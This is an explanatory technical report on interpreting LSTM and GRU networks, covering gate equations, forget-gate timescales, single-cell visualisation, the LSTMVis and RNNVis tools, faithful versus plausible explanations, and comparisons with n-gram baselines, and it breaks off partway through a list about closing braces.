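# Explaining recurrent networks: cell-level analysis of LSTM and GRU units, and attention as a view of information flow

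## Recurrent networks, their gates and what counts as an explanation

A recurrent neural network processes data that come in order, such as the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record. It takes in one element at a time, and after each one it updates a vector called the hidden state, which it carries to the next step. The network makes its predictions from the hidden state, so anything it retains about the beginning of a long sequence has to fit into this fixed-size vector.

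Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the text of *War and Peace* one character at a time. The text has 87 different characters, so each one enters the network as a vector of 87 numbers, with a single 1 and the rest 0. The network outputs a score for each of the 87 candidates for the next character, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. After "Napoleo", a trained network should put nearly all the probability on "n", which requires remembering only a few characters. To close a quotation that opened two hundred characters earlier, the network needs a much longer memory, and its hidden state must contain some trace of the open quotation mark.

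Explaining a recurrent network means finding out what such traces look like and which inputs led to a given prediction. This is difficult even though every weight can be inspected and every step is ordinary arithmetic, and the difficulty starts with the update rule.

### Three update rules

The simplest version takes its name from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

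Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before. The network learns the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$ in training, and uses the same values at every step. The function tanh squashes each result to between −1 and 1.

In this design the whole vector passes through $U$ and tanh at every step, so nothing stays put by default. Training suffers too. It works by sending an error signal, the gradient, backwards through the steps, and over a long sequence the repeated multiplication makes the signal either vanish or explode. Capping the gradient deals with explosions. Vanishing gradients called for a different design, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. It keeps a second vector, the memory $c$, beside the hidden state:

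$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

The network then derives the hidden state from the new memory:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The three vectors that σ outputs are the gates. The forget gate $f$ sets the share of the old memory that the cell keeps, so despite its name, a forget gate at 1 keeps everything. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate value $g$ the cell adds. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, which the rest of the network can use. One coordinate of $c$, together with its gates, is a cell.

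If an LSTM cell holds 0.8 and its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate 0.5 and its candidate −0.4, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. With an output gate of 0.1, the hidden state is only 0.1 × tanh(0.52) ≈ 0.05. An LSTM can therefore hold a value for a long time while almost none of it appears in the hidden state.

The addition in the update of $c$ matters most for training. Karpathy and colleagues explain that a sum passes the gradient back unchanged, so the error signal can travel along the memory for many steps until a forget gate near zero cuts it off.

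The gated recurrent unit or GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, does without the separate memory:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate $r$ scales how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}$. The update gate $z$ then blends old and new. It does the work of the LSTM's forget and input gates at once: a GRU cell can write only as much as it erases. The share it keeps is $1 - z$, so an update gate at 0.02 corresponds to a forget gate at 0.98. (Some software swaps the roles of $z$ and $1 - z$, which is worth checking before reading anything off a GRU.)

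Both gated designs clearly beat the plain one. On *War and Peace*, three-layer networks with nearly equal numbers of parameters reached a test loss of 1.141 for the LSTM, 1.138 for the GRU and 1.239 for the plain network, where lower is better. The choice between the LSTM and the GRU depends mostly on training resources. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, a September 2026 benchmark on intensive-care records, found that the GRU reached 97.2% of the LSTM's accuracy in forecasting the direction of change, using 64.3% of the training resources.

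### How a forget gate sets the length of memory

Suppose a cell stores a value, nothing new enters, and the forget gate stays at a constant $f$. After $n$ steps the cell retains a share $f^n$ of the value. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, turn this into a timescale,

$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

which is the number of steps after which 37% (1/e) of the value remains.

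| Forget gate | Timescale in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.98 | 49.5 | 82% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For gates close to 1, the timescale is nearly $1/(1-f)$, the form that *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses. This form is easier to calculate mentally, with 0.98 giving 50 steps and 0.999 giving 1,000. Those two values are hard to tell apart on a plot of gate values, but because the timescale depends on the distance from 1, one memory lasts twenty times as long as the other. The term "saturated" can also mislead. Karpathy and colleagues call a gate right-saturated when its value is above 0.9 and left-saturated when it is below 0.1, so a forget gate at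 0.91 is right-saturated even though it loses practically everything within 100 steps.

In a working network the forget gate changes at every step, so the share of a stored value that survives is the product of all the gate's values since it was written, and a single value near zero wipes the cell. Mahto and colleagues estimate a cell's timescale from its average forget gate value over test text. In natural language the statistical tie between two words weakens with distance according to a power law, which falls off much more slowly than the exponential decay of any one cell. A mixture of cells can imitate a power law if their timescales follow an inverse gamma distribution, so Mahto and colleagues predicted that distribution in a trained LSTM. An LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, came close to it. When the same network was trained on artificial text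 that preserved only which word tends to follow which, its timescales bunched around one short value.

Fixing many of the timescales in advance to follow the theory lowered the network's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, from 61.40 to 59.69. Almost all of the gain was on uncommon words. So the task requires a spread of timescales, and the gates provide information about it. But the formula for $T$ assumes zero input and ignores what the hidden state feeds back into the cell. It describes how long a cell can hold a value, but not what the value represents.

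### Where recurrent networks are used in 2026

Transformers, which keep every earlier element available and compare each new one with all of them, replaced recurrent networks in most language work after 2017, but recurrent networks are still used in forecasting. *TiRex-2* (2026) describes a time-series model with twelve blocks of xLSTM, a modern revision of the LSTM. It is a foundation model for forecasting. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as trained on large and varied collections of series and then used to forecast data they were not trained on. In hydrology, *AIFL* (2026) presents an LSTM that forecasts daily river flow worldwide.

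Recurrent networks also remain common in work on hospital records. Yoshida, Adelman and colleagues (2026), in *Two-step deep learning for candidemia prediction using time-series electronic health record data*, used a GRU network to predict candidemia, a rare and often fatal bloodstream infection with yeast. The data covered 213,404 patients in Houston, 851 of whom developed the infection, and included 56,875 kinds of recorded event. The network processes a patient's events in order and estimates the risk from the final hidden state alone. A doctor may want to know why the estimate is high, which is a practical form of this report's question.

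Recurrence has also returned in language models, as one kind of layer among others. An attention layer stores something for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent layer stores a state of constant size. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, which are recurrent, and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds models of 120 and 30 billion parameters to the series. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet for each layer of full attention, according to *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a speech model built on Qwen3.5. In Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, 69 of the 93 layers are Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. These layers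 are also recurrent, despite their name.

These newer layers store a matrix where an LSTM stores a vector, but they also have forget gates, and the arithmetic in the table still applies. In Gated DeltaNet, one number scales the entire memory at each step. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate number for each channel. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that this lets it preserve some parts of the memory while dropping others. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) uses the product of Gated DeltaNet's forget gates to predict how strongly something written at one token will affect the output at a later one.

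### Why the stored vector is hard to read

Through the hidden state, each output depends on every input up to that point. This would be manageable if each coordinate of the hidden state evolved independently, but the matrices $U$ couple them, because each gate of each cell uses a weighted sum over all coordinates of the previous hidden state. A single-layer LSTM with 512 cells trained on the *War and Peace* text has about 1.3 million parameters, of which more than a million (4 × 512 × 512) only connect the hidden state to itself.

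Suppose one of the 512 cells has a high value inside quotations and a low value outside. Explaining why it is high now requires explaining why its forget gate stayed open. At each step, that gate depended on all 512 coordinates, and each of those depended on all 512 at the step before, so explaining one cell involves the whole network within two steps.

The loss function rewards good predictions and has no term that ties each cell to one property of the text. A property may therefore be represented in a single cell or spread over fifty, and one cell may help represent several properties. In a BiLSTM, which joins a forward and a backward LSTM at each position, the hidden state also depends on later inputs. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, conclude that the weight attention assigns to each position applies to the word in its context, because the hidden state there already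 includes information from the whole sequence.

### Two families of explanation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of some 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) found few on recurrent networks and sorted them into two groups.

One group of methods analyzes a trained network, without changing it, to find out what it has learned. The survey includes in this group the search for interpretable cells and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network until each input has its share. It also includes fitting a set of decision trees to imitate an LSTM and then studying the trees. The candidemia study belongs in this group too. Yoshida and colleagues applied integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output, and averaged the size of the contributions over patients.

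The other group changes the architecture so that the network also provides some information about how it makes decisions. The best-known example is RETAIN, which Edward Choi and colleagues built for clinical records. It uses attention at two levels to show which past visits, and which entries in them, influenced a prediction. The survey also lists a network whose weights double as the parameters of a statistical model, and a combination of a recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, an older sequence model that is easier to interpret.

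Barredo Arrieta and colleagues link the first group mainly with "feature relevance" and the second with "local explanations", meaning explanations of single decisions. These labels overlap, since relevance propagation also explains one decision at a time. A more reliable distinction is whether the network has been altered. A hospital can apply an analysis of the first kind to a model it already runs, but the analysis is a separate computation and may misdescribe the network. The numbers shown by a redesigned network do enter its predictions, but the hospital has to train that network anew, and those numbers may be weights on hidden states that are as opaque as before.

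### Faithful and plausible explanations

Either kind of explanation can be wrong even when it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that much earlier work had conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that colours the words of a text according to their supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlighted words look sensible and to distrust it when punctuation is highlighted, and they make better decisions as a result. The explanations would do well in a user study, even though the highlighting has nothing to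 do with how the model arrived at any answer. In a more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of the reasons.

From this they conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They apply the same standard to networks designed to be interpretable, so the claim that such a network explains itself needs the same tests as an analysis from outside. One such test erases the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes.

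Faithfulness and plausibility are easily confused. Tutek and Šnajder, writing in the same year, first define a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind the decision. They then suppose an oracle that marks the relevant words as a human reader would, and call attention faithful if most of its weight falls on those words. But this tests plausibility. A network that classifies film reviews by an accidental pattern in the data, such as the length of the title, would fail the test when its attention accurately reflected its use of that pattern.

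Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that anyone who looks for a counter-example will find one. They therefore call for assessing how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can change with the task and the model.

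## Reading what single cells track

The most direct way to analyse a trained recurrent network is to watch one cell while the network reads. Karpathy and colleagues did this with *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. The novel has 3.3 million characters of nearly all plain English. The kernel code, shuffled by file and joined into a text of 6.2 million characters, is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks. Code is useful here because its structure is unambiguous. A person can work out whether any character is inside a comment and how deeply it is indented.

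### Colouring a text by one cell

They trained networks on most of each text (80% of the novel, 90% of the code) to predict the next character. Then they ran held-out text through a trained LSTM and recorded the memory $c$ of each cell at every character. For one cell at a time, they printed the text with each character coloured by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. Finally, they looked for a cell whose colour changed along with a feature of the text that a reader could name.

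The memory can grow well beyond 1 in magnitude, and tanh maps it to a value between -1 and 1. The formula for the hidden state uses the same tanh, so the colour shows what the cell would pass on if its output gate were fully open.

Several cells had a readable pattern. One cell's value started high on each line of *War and Peace* and fell a little with every character until the next line break. Lines in that file run to about 70 characters, so the distance from the last break helps to predict the next one. Another cell was on only inside quotations. In the kernel code, some cells switched on inside the brackets after an "if", others switched on inside comments or strings, and one cell's value rose with the depth of indentation.

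The quote cell held its value through a quotation of about 230 characters. This is surprising because, to save computation, Karpathy and colleagues sent the error signal back through at most 100 steps during training. A mistake at the closing mark could therefore never directly correct what the network had done at an opening mark 230 characters earlier. They suggest that the cell developed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalised to longer ones. They did not test this, but it fits the design of the network, which applies the same weights at every step, so a rule such as "keep the value unless a quotation mark arrives" does not depend on the quotation's length.

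Before this work, researchers knew that an LSTM could in principle contain such a cell, but not whether ordinary training on real text would ever produce one. One clear example shows that it can, even though someone picked the example by hand.

For other claims, a coloured text is much weaker evidence. It shows only that the cell's value rose and fell with the quotations in one passage. In a novel, quotations also contain more questions and more uses of "I" and "you" than the narration around them, and a cell that responded to those would look nearly the same. Deleting a closing quotation mark and running the passage again would help separate the two explanations, because a true quote cell should stay on. Even then, the coloured text would not show whether any prediction depends on the cell.

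### A quote cell worked by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing down weights for a quote cell is a simple exercise. Doing it shows what each gate contributes. In plain typed text, the opening and closing quotation marks are the same character, so the character alone cannot determine the cell's value, and the cell has to flip its sign at every mark.

Let $q_t$ be 1 if character $t$ is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let the cell's weights be such that

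$$f_t = \sigma(10 - 20\,q_t) \qquad i_t = \sigma(-10 + 20\,q_t) \qquad g_t = \tanh(-10\,h_{t-1}) \qquad o_t \approx 1$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is this cell's own coordinate of the hidden state. At a quotation mark the forget gate is near 0 and the input gate near 1, so the cell drops its old value and takes the candidate $g$. At every other character the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the cell keeps what it has. The minus sign in the formula for $g$ makes the candidate the opposite of the current state. Suppose the cell starts at −1, which stands for "outside", and reads a space, then the word "Yes" in quotation marks, then another space:

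| Character | $f$ | $i$ | $h$ before | $g$ | New $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 1 | 0 | −0.76 | +1 | −1 |
| opening mark | 0 | 1 | −0.76 | +1 | +1 |
| each letter of "Yes" | 1 | 0 | +0.76 | −1 | +1 |
| closing mark | 0 | 1 | +0.76 | −1 | −1 |
| space | 1 | 0 | −0.76 | +1 | −1 |

The values are rounded. The candidate has the opposite sign to the state at every character, but the input gate lets it through only at a quotation mark. Round brackets are easier to track because the opening and closing characters differ, so the cell can write +1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one without using its old state.

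The candidate depends on the cell's old value only through the hidden state, so a cell that works this way has to keep its output gate open just before each mark. If the gate were closed then, $h_{t-1}$ would be near 0, so the candidate would be too, and the mark would erase the cell instead of flipping it.

The gates also have to be very close to 0 or 1, because between marks a little of the opposite-signed candidate leaks into the cell at each character. With the weights above, the forget gate is 0.99995 and the input gate is 0.00005, and the cell's value is still 0.98 after 230 characters. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1, it falls from 1 to 0.8 after one character and to nearly 0 after seven.

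A trained cell may work differently. For example, it could add a small positive candidate to its value at each character inside a quotation, and the forget gate would then not have to preserve the value as well. The coloured text would look the same in both cases.

### What gate saturation shows about memory

Gate values give some information about how a cell retains its contents. Karpathy and colleagues ran test text through a three-layer LSTM and measured the share of characters at which each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9). They then plotted each gate as a point, with the two shares as its coordinates.

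Many forget gates were right-saturated much of the time, and several almost always were. Karpathy and colleagues call the cells with these gates nearly perfect integrators, because they add up whatever their input gates let in and lose little of it. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so no cell relied only on the current step. No output gate kept its cell permanently visible in the hidden state or permanently hidden from it.

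These counts are coarse because the right-saturated range covers very different timescales. A forget gate at 0.9, the bottom of that range, keeps only 12% of a value after 20 steps, while keeping half of a value over 230 characters without adding to it requires a gate that averages about 0.997. The counts also leave out timing. A forget gate that is above 0.9 on 99% of characters and near zero on the rest will wipe its cell about once every hundred characters if the closures are evenly spaced, and much less often if they are clustered. The plot is therefore weaker evidence that many cells have long memories than the 230-character quotation is.

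In the second and third layers, most gates were close to 0 or 1 most of the time. First-layer gates had values in between much more often. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and could not explain it.

They saw something similar in a three-layer GRU. In the first layer, the reset gates were almost never right-saturated and the update gates almost never left-saturated. In the update rule used here, $z$ near 1 overwrites the old state, so they took this to mean that the layer barely uses its previous hidden state. That goes somewhat beyond the counts, because an update gate that stays above 0.1 may still keep, say, half of the old value at each step. The counts do suggest that the memory is short, because if $z$ never falls below 0.1, at most 12% of a value is carried over directly after 20 characters.

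The distribution of gate values varies between networks. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained a one-layer LSTM to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* text. Its forget gates were nearly always close to 0 or 1, more often 1. The amount a cell added at each word, $i \odot g$, was close to −1, 0 or +1, so the stored values clustered around whole numbers, as in a counter. By contrast, *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) examined an ordinary LSTM that translated German into English and found gate values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1 over 10,000 sentence pairs. Near-binary gates are common enough to be worth looking for, but an analyst has to check for them in each network.

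### From reading by eye to searching

A network with several hundred cells yields several hundred coloured copies of the text, too many to read. Two visual tools made the search more systematic. One starts from a phrase the user selects, and the other scores every pair of cell and word.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is the first of these. The user selects a phrase and a threshold $\ell$, and a cell counts as "on" wherever its value is at least $\ell$. The tool collects the set $S_1$ of cells that are on at every word of the phrase. The user can also require these cells to be off at the word just before or just after the phrase, which removes cells that are on most of the time. In one example, the phrase is "a little prince", and raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 narrows the selection. Requiring the cells to be off on both sides of the phrase then narrows it further.

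The tool then looks for other places in the corpus with a similar pattern. For a stretch of text from word $a$ to word $b$, it collects the cells that are on throughout,

$$S_2 = \{k : v_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

where $v_{t,k}$ is the value of cell $k$ at word $t$. It ranks the stretches by how many cells they share with the selected phrase, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, and breaks ties in favour of those with fewer extra cells on. If the selected phrase has cells 3, 17, 40 and 88 on, a stretch with all four and one extra cell ranks above a stretch with only three of them. The user sees the 50 best matches, aligned with annotations such as parts of speech, and judges what they have in common.

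Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets up to four levels deep. When they selected the start of a fourth level, the matches were other fourth-level stretches of various lengths. They then used a two-layer LSTM with 650 cells per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank without phrase-type labels. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, which began with different words, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

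They note that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis, so they checked it separately. They computed the set of "on" cells for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, reduced the sets to two dimensions and plotted them. The two kinds of phrase fell into separate regions. This is much better evidence than the list of matches, because it covers all the phrases, not just those that resemble a chosen example. But it is evidence about a pattern across many cells, not about any single cell.

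With a positive threshold, LSTMVis counts a cell that stays at −0.9 throughout a phrase as off. The quote cell worked out above would work equally well with all its signs reversed, but LSTMVis would then select it only outside quotations.

The second tool, RNNVis, keeps the sign. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure how much each word changes each unit. For an LSTM the change at step $t$ is $\Delta c_t = c_t - c_{t-1}$. The same word produces different changes in different contexts, since the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so they define the expected response to a word $w$ as the average over contexts:

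$$s(w) = E\left[\Delta c_t \mid w_t = w\right] \approx \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t = w} (c_t - c_{t-1})$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the test text. The result is a vector with one score for each cell. If "she" occurs three times and changes a cell by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the cell's score for "she" is 0.4. For a GRU or a plain recurrent network, the hidden state replaces $c$. The explanation of a unit is the list of words with the largest scores, positive or negative.

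RNNVis also treats the scores as links between words and units, and groups both at once so that strongly linked words and units end up together. In an LSTM with 200 cells per layer, one group of words contained "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". Cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

The tool helped find a fault in a 50-unit GRU that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display. The expert using the tool suspected that the network performed differently on positive and negative reviews. Ming and colleagues then examined the code and found that positive reviews outnumbered negative ones in the data by about three to one. After the data was balanced and the network retrained, those words appeared,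 and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

Averaging can hide what a cell tracks, as the toy quote cell shows. An opening mark changes that cell by +2 and a closing mark by −2. The two are equally frequent, so the cell's expected response to the quotation mark is zero. Other characters don't change it much either, so the score would not reveal that the cell tracks quotations perfectly. RNNVis can also display the full spread of a cell's responses to a word, which would show the two groups of changes, but a user has to think to look there. Expected response works best for cells that react to a word the same way wherever it occurs, which are the cells that depend least on memory.

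A third approach starts from the network's decisions. Galstyan and Khachatrian, in *Interpreting neurons in an LSTM network*, studied a BiLSTM that converts Armenian written in Latin letters back into the Armenian alphabet. The Latin "t" can stand for three different Armenian letters. For each neuron they made two histograms of its values at "t", one for the cases where a particular Armenian letter was correct and one for all the others, and measured how far apart the histograms were with the Hellinger distance:

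$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}}$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of values that fall in bin $k$. The distance is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. This ranks all the neurons for a given decision with no need for anyone to look at them. It also passes a simple check. When "ts" stands for a single Armenian letter, the choice at "t" depends on the "s" that follows, and the most informative neurons were in the LSTM that reads backwards and has already met the "s".

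The ranking also shows that most neurons took part in several decisions. For example, neuron 70 of the forward LSTM scored 0.95 for one decision about the letter "s" and 0.83 for an unrelated one about "h".

### How many cells are readable

The 2015 paper shows its best examples but does not give the number of cells examined or the number that made no sense. Outside the paper, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and readable. Strobelt and colleagues similarly concluded that single cells with a clear meaning were rare in text and biological sequences, and the exceptions tracked quotes, brackets and commas. In an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, single cells turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and turned off when it resolved. Ming and colleagues found that in language networks nearly every word changes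 nearly every unit.

The exceptions involve quotations, brackets and chord progressions, which have definite beginnings and ends and can each be represented by a single number. Shibata and colleagues report results consistent with this. They inserted brackets into newspaper sentences to mark the grammatical phrases, trained an LSTM on the result and correlated every cell with the depth of nesting. The best cell reached a correlation of 0.998, and its value changed by about 1 at each bracket. When they labelled each bracket with its type of phrase, so that the network had to distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases, groups of cells represented the depth of each type, and no single cell purely represented either. They needed 51 of the 1,000 cells to determine with 99% accuracy whether a word was inside a verb phrase.

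Correlating every cell with a known property is also better than looking for attractive examples, because the results include the weak cells as well as the strong one. Some cells will still match by chance. Someone who examines 700 cells and accepts any match that would arise by chance 1% of the time should expect about seven false matches for each property tried, and a person looking through coloured text tries many properties without keeping count. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) addresses this problem for models of tabular data. Its title refers to an old idea in neuroscience, a neuron that responds only to one concept, such as one's grandmother. The paper measures how strongly and how exclusively a neuron responds to a concept, and works out what values would arise by chance, so that it can test each candidate for significance. Some neurons pass, but nobody applied a test of this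 kind to the cells reported in 2015.

A deeper doubt is whether single units are the right thing to study. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of work on transformers, notes that one neuron often responds to diverse, seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to use combinations of neurons. Single neurons can still be useful, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. Single cells are also worth studying in an LSTM because the gates multiply the memory coordinate by coordinate, which gives each cell its own rate of forgetting. A combination of cells generally has no single rate.

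Interpreting individual units can be difficult even in a network small enough to inspect completely. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained a GRU with only 15 units to work out expressions such as (5 − (2 + 3)), and plotted all 15 while it read. Two units changed sharply whenever the next number had to be subtracted instead of added. A third could have been tracking the scope of a minus sign, and a fourth seemed to respond to minus signs and to other things as well. Gate saturation gave similar hints, with some units holding old values more of the time as the expressions grew longer. Hupkes and colleagues found it hard to draw definite or quantitative conclusions from such plots, and judged that this gets harder as networks get larger. The plots also don't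 show what several units represent together.

One of the two units that followed the switch between adding and subtracting had almost no weight in the layer that produces the answer. It may have influenced the result through the gates of other units or not at all, and its plot doesn't show which. Conversely, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports that removing a group of units together harmed the network's grammar, although most of them had no easily readable pattern.

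## Comparing recurrent networks with n-gram models

Karpathy and colleagues also studied memory by examining only their networks' predictions, without looking at single cells. They compared the networks with models that predict the next character using only a fixed number of preceding characters.

An n-gram model that sees only the last 20 characters makes the same prediction for any two passages that end in the same 20 characters, even if one is inside a quotation and the other is not. A recurrent network that gives the closing quotation mark a higher probability inside the quotation must have used information from further back. A better average score over a whole test text is weaker evidence of this, because the network may also be making better use of the 20 characters that both models see. It therefore matters where in the text the network predicts better, as well as by how much.

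### Two baselines with a fixed horizon

The first baseline is an n-gram model, which counts. For each string of $n$ characters in the training text, it records which characters came next and how often. Many strings in the test text never occurred in training, so the model also has to fall back on shorter strings. Karpathy and colleagues used a standard method for this, modified Kneser-Ney smoothing. In simplified form, it is

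$$P(x \mid s) = \frac{\max(N(sx) - D,\ 0)}{N(s)} + \lambda(s)\,P(x \mid s')$$

Here $s$ is the string of the last $n$ characters, $N(s)$ is the number of times it occurred, and $N(sx)$ is the number of times the character $x$ followed it. The method subtracts a small discount $D$ from each count and gives the freed share of probability, $\lambda(s)$, to the prediction from $s'$, which is $s$ without its first character.

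For example, suppose a string occurred four times, followed three times by "n" and once by "s", and the discount is 0.5. The counts give "n" a probability of 2.5/4 = 0.625 and "s" 0.125, which leaves 0.25 for the shorter string. If the shorter string gives "n" a probability of 0.8, the total for "n" is 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.825. The full method uses different discounts for characters seen once, twice, or three or more times. For the shorter strings, it counts the different contexts a string appeared in rather than how many times it appeared.

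The second baseline is a small feed-forward network, which has no stored state. Its input is the last $n$ characters, encoded as for the recurrent networks and joined end to end. For six characters of *War and Peace*, the input is 6 × 87 = 522 numbers. These pass through one hidden layer with tanh, and a softmax gives the probabilities for the next character.

| Characters seen | Novel, n-gram | Novel, feed-forward | Kernel code, n-gram | Kernel code, feed-forward |
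|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.399 | 2.399 | 2.702 | 2.707 |
| 3 | 1.521 | 1.553 | 1.440 | 1.505 |
| 5 | 1.232 | 1.339 | 1.097 | 1.256 |
| 6 | 1.203 | 1.321 | 1.027 | 1.376 |
| 7 | 1.194 | – | 0.982 | – |
| 9 | 1.194 | – | 0.933 | – |
| 20 | 1.195 | – | 0.889 | – |

The numbers are test losses. With one character, the two baselines are nearly equal. With more characters, the feed-forward network overfits, meaning that it learns patterns that occur only by chance in the training text, so the n-gram model is the stronger baseline.

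### How much the overall loss shows

The best recurrent networks beat the 20-character model on both texts. Karpathy and colleagues report losses of 1.077 against 1.195 on the novel and 0.84 against 0.889 on the kernel code. The 1.077 came from a three-layer GRU, while the best LSTM reached 1.082. The 0.84 came from a two-layer LSTM, although their results table lists a three-layer GRU at 0.829. A loss of 1.195 means that the model gave the correct character a probability of about 30% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 1.077 means about 34%.

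Karpathy and colleagues call this weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back, since Kneser-Ney smoothing was designed for words and may not suit characters. The table gives another reason for caution, which is that the n-gram model stops improving at seven characters on the novel. The eighth to twentieth characters may well contain useful information, but few strings of that length recur within one novel, so the model mostly falls back on shorter ones. A network that used only the last fifteen characters could therefore beat it.

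The kernel code is a harder test because the n-gram model keeps improving as n increases to 20 characters. The networks' lead is smaller there, and only four of the 33 recurrent networks in the study outperformed the n-gram model. All four were in the largest size class and had at least two layers.

The results also show that a recurrent network may remember little in practice, even though its horizon is unlimited in principle. The best plain recurrent network had a loss of 1.239 on the novel and 1.116 on the code, and an n-gram model with only five characters did better on both.

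A cleaner comparison would test the same trained LSTM twice, once with the full text and once with its state reset so that it had only the last 20 characters. Both versions would be equally good at using nearby characters, so any difference would come from how much earlier text was available. Karpathy and colleagues instead examined which characters the LSTM predicted better than the n-gram model.

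### Line breaks and closing braces

For each character in the vocabulary, "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" averages the probability that each model gave it where it actually occurred. In the Linux kernel code, the LSTM's largest advantages over the 20-gram model were on brackets, whitespace and other characters that structure a program. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM had a clear advantage on the line break.

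The line break is a good test because its position depends almost entirely on the distance from the previous one. The 20-character model can rule out a break while the previous one is still within its context. After that, it cannot distinguish the thirtieth character of a line from the sixty-fifth. An LSTM can if it tracks its position in the line, as the line-length cell appears to do.

The closing brace allows a finer test. In the C programming language, braces enclose blocks of code, and the distance from an opening brace to its partner ranges from tens to hundreds of characters. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test text by this distance and averaged the probability that each model gave them:

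- **Up to 20 characters:** the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-character model.
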